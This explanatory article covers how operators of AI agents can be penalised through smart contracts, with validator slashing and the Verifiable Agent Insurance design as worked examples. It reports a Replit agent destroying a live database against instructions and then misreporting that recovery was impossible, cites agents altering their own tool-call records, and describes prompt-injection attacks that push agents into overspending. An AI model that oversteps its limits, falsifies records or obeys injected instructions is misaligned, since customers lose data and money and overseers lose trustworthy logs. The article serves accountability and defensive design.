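# How policy violations by AI agents are proven, penalised and recorded on a blockchain

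## What it takes to penalise an AI agent through a smart contract

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools such as a payment service, a database or an email account. The person or company that runs the agent, its operator, can promise customers that the agent will follow stated rules. The operator can back this promise by locking money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them only as its code allows. If someone proves a breach, the contract takes some or all of the money. Most systems that do this for AI agents are prototypes or drafts from 2025 and 2026, though some blockchains already use much the same method to fine those who run the computers that maintain them.

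Suppose a firm hires an AI agent to buy office supplies, and the agent's operator promises that no single payment will exceed $200. The agent then pays $900 for a printer. Seven things have to happen for the operator to be penalised for that payment, two of them before the agent starts work.

1. The operator fixes the rule, "no payment above $200", and the penalty for breaking it, say $1,000. Publishing a fingerprint of the rule on the blockchain keeps the operator from rewording it later.
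2. The operator locks collateral in the contract, say $5,000, and can withdraw it only on the contract's terms.
3. Software around the agent records each action: the tool, the payee, the amount, the result, any permission the firm gave. The ordered record is a trace.
4. A monitor reports the breach. Here it is the firm, which finds $900 on its card statement, but some designs let any outsider watch and complain. The reporter usually puts down a deposit, the claim bond, and loses it if the accusation fails.
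5. A verifier compares the evidence with the rule and returns a verdict. Depending on the design, the verifier is a program, a trusted company or a jury. Some designs skip the verdict and accept any claim that nobody disputes within a fixed time.
6. The contract slashes. It takes $1,000 from the collateral and pays the firm or the reporter, or destroys the money, as its code directs.
7. Someone enters the outcome in a public record attached to the agent's identity, where the next customer can look it up. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, defines one such record.

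The contract locks and slashes the stake on its own, but the recording and deciding mostly happen elsewhere, and the contract will pay out even if the verdict is wrong. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protocols for commerce between agents, describes the same weakness in ordinary payments. An escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until someone approves the delivery, can work as designed and still release the money on an approval that has little to do with the quality of the work.

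### Why anyone wants a penalty after the fact

An operator who can block every payment above $200 should do so, but some failures are harder to foresee. In July 2025 (on the 18th, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page), an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also wrongly told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand.

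*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) finds the remedies available to a customer in that position unsatisfactory. Replit's chief executive promised a refund, but nothing obliged him to. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic issued in mid-2025 cap liability, with some exceptions, at twelve months of fees, which may bear no relation to the loss. To prove a claim, the customer may also have to ask the company for logs that only it holds.

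None of this requires a blockchain, since a platform that both sides trust could hold the deposit and pay it out. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, compared the two arrangements in tests of their own settlement protocol, and both paid out identically for covered losses. But with a platform, the customer has to trust an operator that can refuse to accept a complaint or keep the money after losing a dispute, and whose records may disappear when it closes. The case for a smart contract is therefore weak when the parties already share a platform they trust.

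### The operator pays, whatever the agent did

The operator pays a penalty "on the agent". The two are easy to confuse, partly because the phrase suggests that the agent feels the penalty. Hua and colleagues, who call the operator the "provider", describe the agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls. Taking $1,000 from the operator changes neither the model nor the harness, but it gives the operator a reason to change them by testing more, granting fewer permissions or switching to another model. The penalty therefore deters violations only as far as the operator can control what the agent does.

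The other parties have interests too. The operator may be careless, or may drag out a claim to delay paying. A customer may exaggerate a loss, or may provoke a breach in order to collect compensation. For instance, the customer could plant hidden instructions that lead the agent to overspend. Hua and colleagues accept claims for breaches provoked this way, because they hold that an agent should keep to its rules whatever text it processes.

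The agent's own account cannot settle a dispute either, so a usable trace has to come from software that the agent cannot rewrite. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hua and colleagues report that METR found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

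### What a contract can read, and who has to tell it the rest

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. They add transactions in blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a change to an old entry shows up in every later block. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, call such ledgers tamper-evident and tamper-resistant and warn against the popular word "immutable". In 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain moved to a new version to return about $50 million that an attacker had taken.

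The computers that execute a smart contract must all reach the same result, so the contract cannot look up outside information. Ethereum's documentation page *Oracles* gives the example of a contract that depends on the dollar price of ether, the network's currency. If each computer fetched the price from a website, the answers would differ from moment to moment, and the computers could not agree on what the contract had done. A contract can use only data that is already on its ledger or passed to it in a transaction. It can use the ledger alone to establish, for example, that an account's owner signed a transaction or that the account holds enough money to cover it.

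In the printer example, whether the contract can check the purchase by itself depends on how the agent paid. If the agent sent $900 in a dollar-pegged token on the same blockchain, the amount is on the ledger and the contract can compare it with 200. If it used the firm's credit card, the ledger has no record of the purchase, and someone or something has to attest to it.

Services that bring outside data onto a blockchain are called oracles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that an oracle can show that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. For example, an oracle might prove that the bank's website lists a $900 card payment, but this would not show whether the agent or an employee with the same card number made it.

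Several techniques make attestations harder to fake.

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Blockchains are public by default and charge for computation, so an operator would normally keep the trace private and publish only its hash, known as a commitment. Anyone who later receives the trace can check that it still matches the hash. But the check doesn't show whether the trace was accurate when the software hashed it. If the entry for the printer already read $190 at that point, the check will still succeed.

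A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly that message. The message may still be false, so whose key signed it matters a good deal. Bindschaedler and colleagues give more weight to a receipt signed by the company that provides the tool than to one signed by the operator's own software. For the printer, the bank's signature would be stronger evidence than the operator's.

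A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot inspect or alter. It can also issue signed evidence of which program ran inside it and what the program produced. If the logging software ran in such an environment, an operator could not secretly replace it with a version that omits unfavourable entries. However, Allen and colleagues explain that these environments were designed to guard against hostile software and not against someone with physical access to the hardware. This limit matters here because the suspect may own the machine.

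A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A contract could verify a short proof that "the trace behind this commitment contains a payment above $200" without revealing the firm's other purchases. Hua and colleagues suggest using such proofs in place of a trusted verifier. Proving that a recorded amount exceeds a limit takes far less computation than proving that a large language model computed its output correctly. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of about a minute even for networks of some 18 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Whoever makes the proof needs the trace, however, and an operator who would lose by the proof has no reason to help, so a design also has to penalise operators who don't respond.

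### Rules a program can decide

A rule is objective if a program can tell from recorded data, without interpretation, whether the agent broke it. Hua and colleagues contrast "never send money to account 183509" with "never send money to people I don't like". A program can check the first rule by matching the account number, but the second requires judgement, as would a promise that the purchasing agent will make no unreasonable purchases. Sun and colleagues similarly divide agents' tasks into those with an acceptance test that a program can run and those that someone has to assess.

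Whether a program can check for a violation or a person has to judge it depends as much on how the agent keeps its records as on the rule. Suppose the operator promises that the agent will get the firm's approval before any payment above $200. If the firm approves by pressing a button, and the harness logs the payee and amount with the approval, a program can match the approval to the payment. If the firm instead writes in a chat, "get a decent printer, don't worry too much about the price", two fair-minded people might disagree about whether the agent had permission to spend $900.

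Objective rules have their own weakness, because a program checks only their wording. An agent that makes five payments of $180 for the printer spends the same $900 without breaking a per-payment limit. To prevent this, the operator also has to promise a cap on total spending over some period. The program can also penalise a purchase the firm is happy with, since a valid claim over a $900 printer would cost the operator $1,000 even if the firm was delighted with it.

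### When a violation does not pay

The usual test of whether a penalty is large enough compares it with what the offender stands to gain. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a paper on deterring collusion, traces the comparison to the economist Gary Becker. Let G be the operator's gain from a violation, S the amount slashed, and q the chance that someone both notices the violation and proves it. The operator keeps G either way and loses S with probability q, so the expected profit is G − q × S. The violation does not pay if

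q × S ≥ G.

Say the printer shop pays the operator a secret commission of $300 for steering the order its way. If the firm checks half its statements and can prove the breach in 80% of its complaints, q is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × $1,000 = $400, so the commission is not worth taking. If the firm checks only one statement in five, q drops to 0.16 and the expected penalty to $160, and the operator gains $140 on average. The penalty would have to rise to $1,875 to deter the operator again. At that rate of checking, even losing the full $5,000 collateral would not deter a gain above $800.

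The calculation assumes that the operator keeps the commission after being caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for penalising false reports in supply chains, derives a lower threshold ($1,575 in the example) for cases where detection also reverses the gain, but treats the version above as the safer target. The chance of detection, q, is harder to supply than the other numbers, and it varies. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, puts the chance of catching an agent that manipulates timing at about zero to above 0.9, depending on how closely the system checks.

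The commission also makes this case simpler than many real ones will be. If the agent had simply bought the printer by mistake, the operator would have gained nothing from the purchase itself. G would then be whatever the operator saved by testing the agent less or leaving out a spending block, and q × S would have to be weighed against that saving over all the agent's purchases. An outsider can rarely observe the saving, so a customer who reads that an agent has $5,000 behind it still cannot tell whether that is enough.

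## Violations a contract can check by itself: validator slashing and wallet rules

Proof-of-stake blockchains already fine the people who run them, under rules that a program can check without outside help. Anyone can join Ethereum as a validator by locking at least 32 ETH. The validator's software votes on which blocks belong to the ledger and occasionally proposes a new one. A validator that votes for two conflicting versions of the ledger could help a thief spend the same money once in each, so the protocol takes some of its locked ETH. This rule is part of the blockchain's software rather than a smart contract, but it has the same parts: collateral, evidence, a check and a penalty.

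### An Ethereum double vote, step by step

Suppose an operator runs a 32 ETH validator and keeps a backup computer with the same signing key. Both computers are running when they receive slightly different blocks, and each signs its own vote.

Every vote names a target epoch (an epoch lasts a little over six minutes), and a validator may sign only one vote per target. Two different votes with the same target and the same validator's signature therefore prove the offence. Benjamin Edgington reproduces the check in eth2book's *Part 3* (2026), an annotated edition of Ethereum's rules. It makes two comparisons, to confirm that the votes differ and that their target epochs match. A second condition detects a vote whose range of epochs encloses that of another vote by the same validator. Further code verifies the signatures and confirms that the protocol has not already slashed the validator.

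Anyone can submit the two votes as evidence, even someone hostile to the operator, because a forged vote would fail the signature check. The penalty starts once a validator includes the votes in a block, where every computer on the network repeats the check.

The operator then loses money in three ways. The first is an immediate fine. Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which contains the current amounts, sets it at 1/4,096 of the validator's effective balance (roughly, its stake up to a cap), or about 0.0078 ETH on 32 ETH. Before the Electra upgrade, the fine was 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for Ethereum's main network in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

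The second loss comes during the validator's forced exit. The protocol holds its stake for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days, and charges the validator throughout as if it were missing every vote. In eth2book's *Part 2*, Edgington calculates that this costs up to 0.083 ETH on a network of 500,000 validators. That is about ten times today's immediate fine.

The third is the correlation penalty, which the protocol takes halfway through the 36 days. Let B be the validator's effective balance, T the total active stake, and X the combined stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after the offence. The penalty is

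min(B, 3 × X × B / T).

The table applies this to a 32 ETH validator. Its first row assumes 38.6 million ETH staked in total, a figure from CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*.

| Stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.00008 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| One-third of all stake or more | 32 ETH |

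The operator with the backup computer would therefore lose less than 0.1 ETH, well under 1% of the stake, while a member of a large conspiracy would lose the entire stake. A lone double vote cannot reverse the ledger, so the operator would gain almost nothing from one. The gain is large only when many validators offend together, and the penalty grows with their number.

Scaling penalties this way would suit agents less well. An agent acting alone can delete a customer's database, and the correlation penalty would be close to zero. Conversely, if a thousand agents broke a rule in the same month because they all ran on the same faulty model, their operators would be penalised as heavily as if they had colluded.

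### Who receives the reward

The reward for reporting a double vote is 1/4,096 of the offender's effective balance, again about 0.0078 ETH. In practice, all of it goes to the validator that proposes the block containing the evidence. The code allows seven-eighths of the reward to go to a separate whistleblower, but Ethereum does not use this option. One reason, according to Edgington, is that a proposer could submit someone else's report as its own. The specification gives the whistleblower's share to the proposer by default, although Rated's guide describes a payment to the whistleblower.

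The people who search for double votes are therefore mostly unpaid. Edgington thinks this has worked so far because a single volunteer who shares the evidence is enough.

As a side effect, the Electra upgrade also made the reward for reporting a violation equal to the immediate fine. An operator who reported its own validator in a block it also proposed would therefore recover the full immediate fine and lose only the later penalties. Edgington's guide still uses the older amounts, under which the reward was much smaller than the immediate fine, so every slashing destroyed money on balance.

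### Tendermint and the harder case of a missing vote

Tendermint, the consensus protocol behind the Cosmos Hub and several other blockchains, similarly destroys part of a validator's stake for double-signing. The survey *Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* defines double-signing as signing two votes of the same type in the same round, either for two different blocks or one for a block and one for no block.

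Many Tendermint chains also penalise validators that go offline, but the evidence for this is weaker than a pair of conflicting signatures. The Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building such chains, counts how often a validator's votes appear in a sliding window of recent blocks. A validator that falls below a minimum is suspended for a time and can lose some of its stake. But each block's proposer chooses which votes on the previous block to include, as long as they carry more than two-thirds of the voting power. A validator can therefore vote on time and still be counted as absent because a proposer left its vote out.

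### Slashing mostly catches mistakes

Slashing is rare on Ethereum. An undated glossary by the crypto vendor Spark counts fewer than 500 slashed validators out of more than 1.2 million since 2020, or about 0.04%, and attributes most cases to operational mistakes. As far as Edgington can tell, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two computers, perhaps to avoid downtime. In the other case, a proposer attacked a relay, a service that passes finished blocks from specialist builders to validators.

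A low count could also mean that offenders escape. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) claimed that more than 75% of such violations on Ethereum had gone unpunished, but left open whether a software bug explained the result. In a reply with the same title, Paul Hauner reported that he and others could not verify the claim, and he tried to refute one of its cases. The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence that slashing fails.

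The rules also miss harm that involves no conflicting signatures. In 2026 the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators, backed by more than 523,000 ETH, after a security incident. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that a researcher, prompted by the announcement, found that the block rewards of 18 MetaMask validators, worth less than $1,000 in total, had gone to a stranger's address. Sending a reward to the wrong address is not a slashable offence, so the protocol could not penalise it, although MetaMask considered the incident serious enough to withdraw $1.4 billion.

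### When the penalty comes too late

Even perfect evidence has no effect until the penalty executes. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, define a slashing mechanism as three procedures:

- *Generate evidence* produces evidence that a particular validator misbehaved. For a double vote, this only means collecting the two signed messages.
- *Verify evidence* is a fixed program that accepts or rejects it.
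- *Apply the slash* calculates the validator's new balance. It must recognise an offence that it has already punished, even if someone submits the same evidence in a different format, so that nobody pays twice.

The new balance takes effect only once a transaction containing it is in a finalised block, which the validators have agreed not to reverse. The offenders may be among the validators who finalise that block, and Chung and Liu-Zhang construct an attack that exploits this weakness.

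1. Validators who are willing to cheat register with a public smart contract before a deadline. Registering is not a double vote, so it creates no evidence that could cost them their stake.
2. At the deadline the contract adds up their voting power. If they have too little to control the blockchain, everyone goes back to honest voting and nobody has lost anything.
3. If they have enough, they finalise two conflicting blocks and profit, for instance by spending the same money twice.
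4. They keep every slashing transaction out of later blocks until they have withdrawn their stake.

Here a would-be attacker can find out whether others will join without risking its stake, contrary to the usual defence of slashing. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that no participant can do better by being the only one to depart from the plan, whatever the others turn out to be like. This holds for any gain from the attack above zero, however small compared with the stake.

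Paying validators to report each other does not necessarily help. In a second version of the contract, each participant also deposits at least as much as it could collect in total rewards for reporting the others. If the protocol slashes any participant, the contract burns every deposit, so a participant who reports another gains nothing.

The result depends on strong conditions, and Chung and Liu-Zhang say they are not describing a deployable attack. The group must be able to finalise conflicting blocks and control which transactions get in, which takes more power than splitting the ledger alone. In Tendermint, more than two-thirds of the voting power would be enough. The model also assumes the group can withdraw on schedule and the attack does not reduce the value of the group's tokens. It leaves out "social slashing", in which the community takes the attackers' stake through a vote, a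 court or a new version of the blockchain.

The withdrawal assumption looks especially generous for Ethereum, whose specification lets at most 256 ETH leave per epoch. At that rate, two-thirds of 38.6 million ETH would take well over a year to leave, and the attackers' share of the votes would shrink as they left. The attack is a good reason not to assume that $100 billion of stake provides $100 billion of security, but it doesn't show that slashing fails to deter smaller groups.

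Unlike these attackers, the operator of a purchasing agent rarely controls the blockchain that holds the collateral. But if the operator can withdraw its $5,000 a week after the agent buys the $900 printer, and the firm's card statement arrives after a month, the collateral will be gone by the time the firm has proof. The contract therefore has to hold the collateral for longer than it takes to discover a breach, prove it and submit the claim. Ethereum can release the stake of a validator that leaves in good standing about 27 hours after its exit because double votes come to light quickly, whereas a corrupted backup might go unnoticed for months.

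### Wallet rules that block the violation

Some agents pay from a blockchain wallet, which can be a smart contract. ERC-8196, a draft Ethereum standard, describes a wallet that checks every action against its owner's policy before carrying it out. The draft's interface has no function for locking or slashing collateral.

The policy names the agent and the owner, and lists the permitted actions and the contracts the agent may or may not call. It sets a maximum value per transaction, an optional daily limit, and start and end dates. It also sets the highest risk score the agent may have under ERC-8126, a companion standard for vetting agents. The draft calls this maximum the "minimum verification score", although a lower score means less risk.

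Suppose the policy allows 0.1 ETH per transaction and the agent tries to pay an approved printer shop 0.4 ETH. The agent signs a request that contains the payee, the amount, the hash of the policy and a number that prevents anyone from submitting the request twice. The wallet checks the agent's registration, its risk score, the policy's dates, the signature, the payee and the amount. The amount is too high, so the wallet rejects the request with the error "ValueExceedsLimit". A request to pay the same shop 0.05 ETH would go through, and the wallet would log it.

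The request also includes a commitment to a random number. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a dishonest hosting company could rerun the agent until it proposed a payment that suited the company. The commitment makes this harder by fixing the randomness in advance, though some risk remains, according to the draft.

Each entry in the audit trail contains the hash of the one before, as blocks on a blockchain do. The wallet's developer may store the entries elsewhere and publish only a combined hash on the blockchain from time to time. Until the developer publishes the next combined hash, whoever stores the recent entries could rewrite them and recalculate their hashes undetected. The trail may also omit rejected requests, because Ethereum discards the log entries of a failed transaction. Unless the developer logs those requests separately, a customer may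 see no sign that an agent tried to overspend every day.

If the wallet enforces the limit correctly, a penalty for exceeding it adds very little. The contract blocks the payment, so the operator gains nothing, and nobody has to watch for a violation, prove it or lock up $1,000 to discourage it. The contract can do this because the money in the wallet can only move through it. Ethereum cannot prevent double votes this way because validators sign votes on their own computers. Each vote looks valid by itself, and the offence exists only once a validator has signed two.

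A penalty is still useful for whatever gets past the wallet's checks. The draft measures its limits in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A payment in a dollar-pegged token is a call to the token's contract that moves no ether, so a simple comparison with the limit would let any amount through. The wallet's developer has to add code that reads the token amount from the call and checks it separately. The policy also doesn't cover the firm's credit card or stop the agent from paying an approved shop for a printer the firm doesn't need.

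### What most agent violations lack

A validator must sign every vote, so the evidence against it carries its own signature and reaches other validators during its normal work. When an AI agent deletes a database, the main evidence is usually the operator's log, unless someone else has signed records of the agent's tool calls.

A double vote is also an offence in every context. Nobody can give a validator permission to sign two votes for the same target, and honest software running on a single computer never does so. Chung and Liu-Zhang use the term "honest-stake safety" for the requirement that no validator that follows the protocol can be convicted on accepted evidence. Few rules for agents come close to meeting this requirement. A $900 payment breaks the $200 limit unless the firm approved it, so the verifier needs the record of approvals as well as the payment. An operator that keeps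 the records might invent an approval, and a firm that keeps them might delete one, much as a Tendermint proposer can leave out a vote.

*Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) compares the penalties of the largest proof-of-stake networks. It also notes that an automatic penalty needs a rule written in advance, but people use agents partly to handle situations they did not foresee. Afterwards, it is often hard to tell whether an agent broke a rule or used its judgement as its owner intended.

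Ethereum calculates the penalty for a double vote from only the offender's stake, the total slashed and the total staked. The formula does not include the harm the vote caused, and no victim receives any of the money. A firm that has lost its customer database wants compensation, and two signatures, though enough to prove a double vote, would not show how much the data was worth.

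## Verifiable Agent Insurance: proving a breach from signed tool-call records

Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI) pays the customer when an agent breaks a rule, which Ethereum's penalties for validators never do. Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed the design in October 2026 and built a working prototype. The operator keeps the log of what the agent did, but it must publish hashes of the log while the agent works and give the user signed receipts, so it cannot secretly rewrite the log afterwards. If the operator refuses to produce the log, it loses the dispute.

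### A promise about email

Suppose an operator promises that its email assistant will write only to people on a list. In Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI), the promise consists of a rule, its settings and two sums of money.

- The predicate, φ(T; θ), is a small program that reads the trace T and returns "violated" or "satisfied". Here it checks whether any recorded email went to someone outside the list. The same trace and settings always give the same answer.
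- The parameters, θ, are the settings: the name of the email tool, the field that contains the recipient, and the list itself, which includes Alice.
- The payout, p, is what a user receives for a valid claim. In this example it is 0.1 ETH, or about $260 at the exchange rate that the paper's fee figures imply.
- The reserve, R, is the collateral behind the promise. It starts at 1 ETH here and can never start below p.

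The prototype includes five kinds of predicate, which cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside a permitted scope, payments, recipients of data, and limits on how often or how much the agent may act. The contract stores the payout and the hashes of the predicate and its parameters, so the operator cannot change either without registering a new promise.

All users share the reserve. With these numbers it can pay ten claims, however many users the assistant has. The operator chooses the size of the reserve, and the prototype does not check it against the number of users.

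### Recording what the assistant does

Before a session starts, the operator registers it on the blockchain together with the user's payout address. Only that user can file a claim about the session.

Agent harnesses usually send every tool call through one shared piece of code. VAI's recording software attaches there, so the operator does not have to modify each tool. It stores the tool's name, the arguments and the reported result, along with any permission the user gave through the harness. Each permission covers one exact call, so approval to send a message to Alice does not cover an edited message or a different recipient.

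The trace stays in the operator's database. After every ten new records, or after 30 seconds, the software publishes a hash of all the records so far. At the end of the session it publishes a hash of the complete trace.

This leaves a short gap before a published hash covers each record. During the gap, an operator could delete the record of an email and then publish a hash of the shortened trace. In tests with Hermes, an open-source agent harness, the gap averaged 12.5 seconds, and the longest gap in a session averaged 33.9 seconds.

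### Receipts that the user keeps

Signed checkpoints close this gap. After each record, the software computes a running hash,

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ)),

where H is the hash function, Tₙ is the latest record and ‖ joins two pieces of data. As in a blockchain, changing one record alters every later value. The software signs cₙ with a key made for the session and sends it to an application on the user's side, which stores it as a receipt.

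The software can record a call's result only after the call finishes, and a dishonest operator might run a call and never sign the record. The software therefore also signs an announcement before each call, committing it to the tool and the arguments. It runs the call only after the user's application has checked and stored the announcement. A trace that leaves out the call will then contradict the user's receipt.

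Hua and colleagues tested this on Base, a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. An agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the operator deleted the record before publishing its hash. When the user filed a claim without a receipt, the verifier found no violation. When the user attached the receipt, the verifier ruled against the operator. A user whose application doesn't store receipts has only the published hashes, which are not enough if the operator deletes a record before publishing its hash.

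### From the complaint to the payout

Suppose the assistant sends an invoice to Bob, who is not on the list, and the user notices it in her sent folder.

1. She files a claim that names the session and the promise, attaches her latest receipt and puts down a claim bond. The design only requires the bond to be above zero. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH for her, which leaves 0.9 ETH in the reserve.
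2. The operator has three days to send the trace and the parameters to the verifier.
3. The verifier recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published ones and with the receipt.
4. If everything matches, the verifier runs the predicate. It finds the email to Bob and reports a violation.
5. The contract pays her 0.1 ETH and returns her bond.

The claim can also end in other ways.

| What happens | The 0.1 ETH | The claim bond |
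|---|---|---|
| The trace shows no violation | Returns to the reserve | Goes to the operator |
| The operator sends no trace within three days | Goes to the user | Returns to the user |
| The trace contradicts a published hash or a receipt | Goes to the user | Returns to the user |
| The verifier never gives a verdict | Returns to the reserve once the user withdraws the claim | The user can recover it after ten days |
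| The verifier finds a violation, but the reserve is too low | The user waits in a queue for new funds | Returns to the user |

The rule on missing traces matters most because, without it, an operator could defeat a valid claim by withholding the evidence. The operator also cannot avoid liability by leaving the session open, because the contract will not accept a verdict of "no violation" until the final hash is on the blockchain.

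However, an operator that withholds the trace pays the same 0.1 ETH as one that loses the claim, so it may prefer to withhold a trace that contains something more embarrassing than the alleged breach. An honest operator can also lose by default, for instance if its server crashes before saving a record for which the user has a receipt. Hua and colleagues therefore warn that a payout does not by itself prove that the agent broke a rule. Anyone using an operator's payouts to judge its agent's conduct would need to know how each claim ended.

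The user has 30 days after the final hash to file a claim. An operator that retires a promise can withdraw the reserve only after 30 days have passed and all open claims have ended. This gives users enough time to file over a breach they discover within a few weeks, but not over one that takes months to discover.

### What the user still has to trust

The receipts and hashes can't show that the software recorded everything. Hua and colleagues assume that the operator installs the recording software unmodified at every point where the agent can call a tool or receive permission. They also assume that the recorded results are true and that the agent cannot alter the harness or invent an approval. Investigators have found AI agents altering their own records, so the last assumption depends on isolating the harness from the agent.

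VAI assumes that the operator may delete or withhold records after the fact but will not tamper with the software that creates them. This is somewhat odd, since an operator willing to hide records may well be willing to tamper with the software too. For example, it could send some of the assistant's emails through a second program that VAI doesn't monitor, and the user would receive no receipt for them. The paper leaves modified harnesses and work delegated to unmonitored agents to future research.

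The verifier must also be honest and reasonably prompt. In the prototype, it is an independent service whose verdict the contract accepts without checking. A verifier that took bribes from operators could reject every valid claim, and the users would lose their bonds as well. The ten-day rule helps only if the verifier does nothing.

Finally, the user has to notice the breach, because in this design only the user can file a claim. An email to Bob is easy to find in a sent folder, but a user would find it much harder to notice that the assistant had copied their contacts to an outside server, even if the trace showed it clearly.

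### Replacing the verifier with a proof

Instead of relying on the verifier, the operator could give the contract a zero-knowledge proof that it has a trace matching the published hashes and that the registered predicate returns "satisfied" for this trace. The operator could run the verification itself, since it could not produce a valid proof of a false result.

The three-day deadline would give the operator a reason to cooperate, because an operator that could not prove its innocence in time would lose by default.

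Hua and colleagues mention the idea but did not build it, and it would solve only one of the problems. If the harness never recorded the email to Bob, the operator could truthfully prove that the trace contains no violation.

### How many violations the checks found

The team tested VAI on three collections of simulated tasks. The first, AgentDojo, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The collection had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases when *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it, and the team used a version with 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The second, τ³-bench, has 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The third, ClawsBench, has 60 office tasks, which the team gave to OpenClaw, another open-source agent.

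The results below are from the paper's revision of 24 November 2026. A run counted as detected if VAI found at least one violation in it, even if it missed others. "Structured records" means that the harness also stores facts such as the user's consent in machine-readable form.

| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected with the original harness | Detected with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
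| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | 399 (93.4%) |
| τ³-bench and ClawsBench | 282 | 52 (18.4%) | 167 (59.2%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

AgentDojo accounts for 60% of the violations and nearly 90% of the original detections, so the overall rate mostly reflects how well VAI catches one kind of attack. In the other two benchmarks, the agents mostly broke ordinary workplace rules with no attacker involved, and the original harness let more than 80% of those runs through.

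Many of the missed violations concern consent. The customer-service agents in τ³-bench are supposed to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking or an order, but the customer confirms in conversation, and a program that reads only tool calls cannot interpret that conversation.

An earlier version of the paper reported 42.2% detection overall and estimated that added structured records would raise it to 83.0%. For that estimate, a language model judged whether extra records would have exposed each missed violation, and people reviewed its answers. Outside AgentDojo, the estimate was 212 of 269 runs, or 78.8%, well above the revised figure of 59.2%.

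If the user reports a real breach that the predicate cannot detect, the verifier will find the promise satisfied and she will lose her bond.

A lower detection rate also weakens deterrence. Suppose users notice half of all violations and always complain about those they notice. At a detection rate of 59.2%, the chance of a payout is 0.5 × 0.592, or about 0.3, and the operator expects to lose 0.03 ETH for each session with a violation. At 18.4%, the expected loss falls to about 0.009 ETH, less than a tenth of the advertised payout.

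### Why AgentDojo is a favourable test

According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), AgentDojo checks whether an attack has succeeded by running a program over the tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment. VAI uses much the same kind of data. Some program could therefore already recognise every violation in this part of the test, but not every violation of workplace rules in general.

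It also matters whether the team wrote its promises with the attacks in mind. Nineteen of the promises are lists of permitted destinations for payments, emails, shared files, Slack messages, web requests and calendar invitations. The team filled these lists from structured data in the simulated environment as it stood before the attacker added anything, so nobody had to know an attacker's address to write them.

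But the team knew the type of attack. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, and many of its 35 attacker goals involve sending money or information to the attacker, so a list of permitted destinations is an obvious defence. An operator writing promises for a new product would have to guess which tools an attacker might abuse.

The change between the two versions of the paper is another reason for caution. Both count 427 successful attacks, but the earlier version reports detecting only 248 (58.1%). Since the number of attacks is the same, the improvement to 93.4% probably came from better promises or better checks, which the team would have written after seeing what the first set missed. This is a normal way to improve software, but it means the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect new attacks.

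### Who decided what counted as a violation

AgentDojo has its own test for a successful attack, but the other two benchmarks did not label every policy breach, so the team had to label the breaches itself. For the earlier version, two people and three language models independently labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks. The team used these samples to estimate each model's error rate, then had the three models label the remaining runs, giving more weight to the more reliable models.

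On the samples, the models' weighted vote matched the majority of all five labellers in 29 of 30 runs for τ³-bench and 30 of 30 for ClawsBench. This is limited evidence that the vote agrees with human judgement, because three of the five labellers were the models themselves. Whenever the models agreed with each other, their vote had to match the majority, whatever the two people thought. Comparing the vote with the two people's labels alone would have been a better test.

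The labelled violation rate also depended heavily on the agent. In the earlier version, the models labelled 265 of 328 τ³-bench runs, which used two fairly small language models, as containing violations, compared with 4 of 60 ClawsBench runs, which used a stronger one. Four violating runs are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### The hotel email and other false alarms

In runs without a violation, VAI raised a false alarm 6.7% of the time with the original harness and 7.4% with structured records. One case from AgentDojo shows the usual cause. A user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address into the request. The agent sent the email, but the address was not on the list of permitted recipients and the predicate does not read the conversation, so VAI reported a violation.

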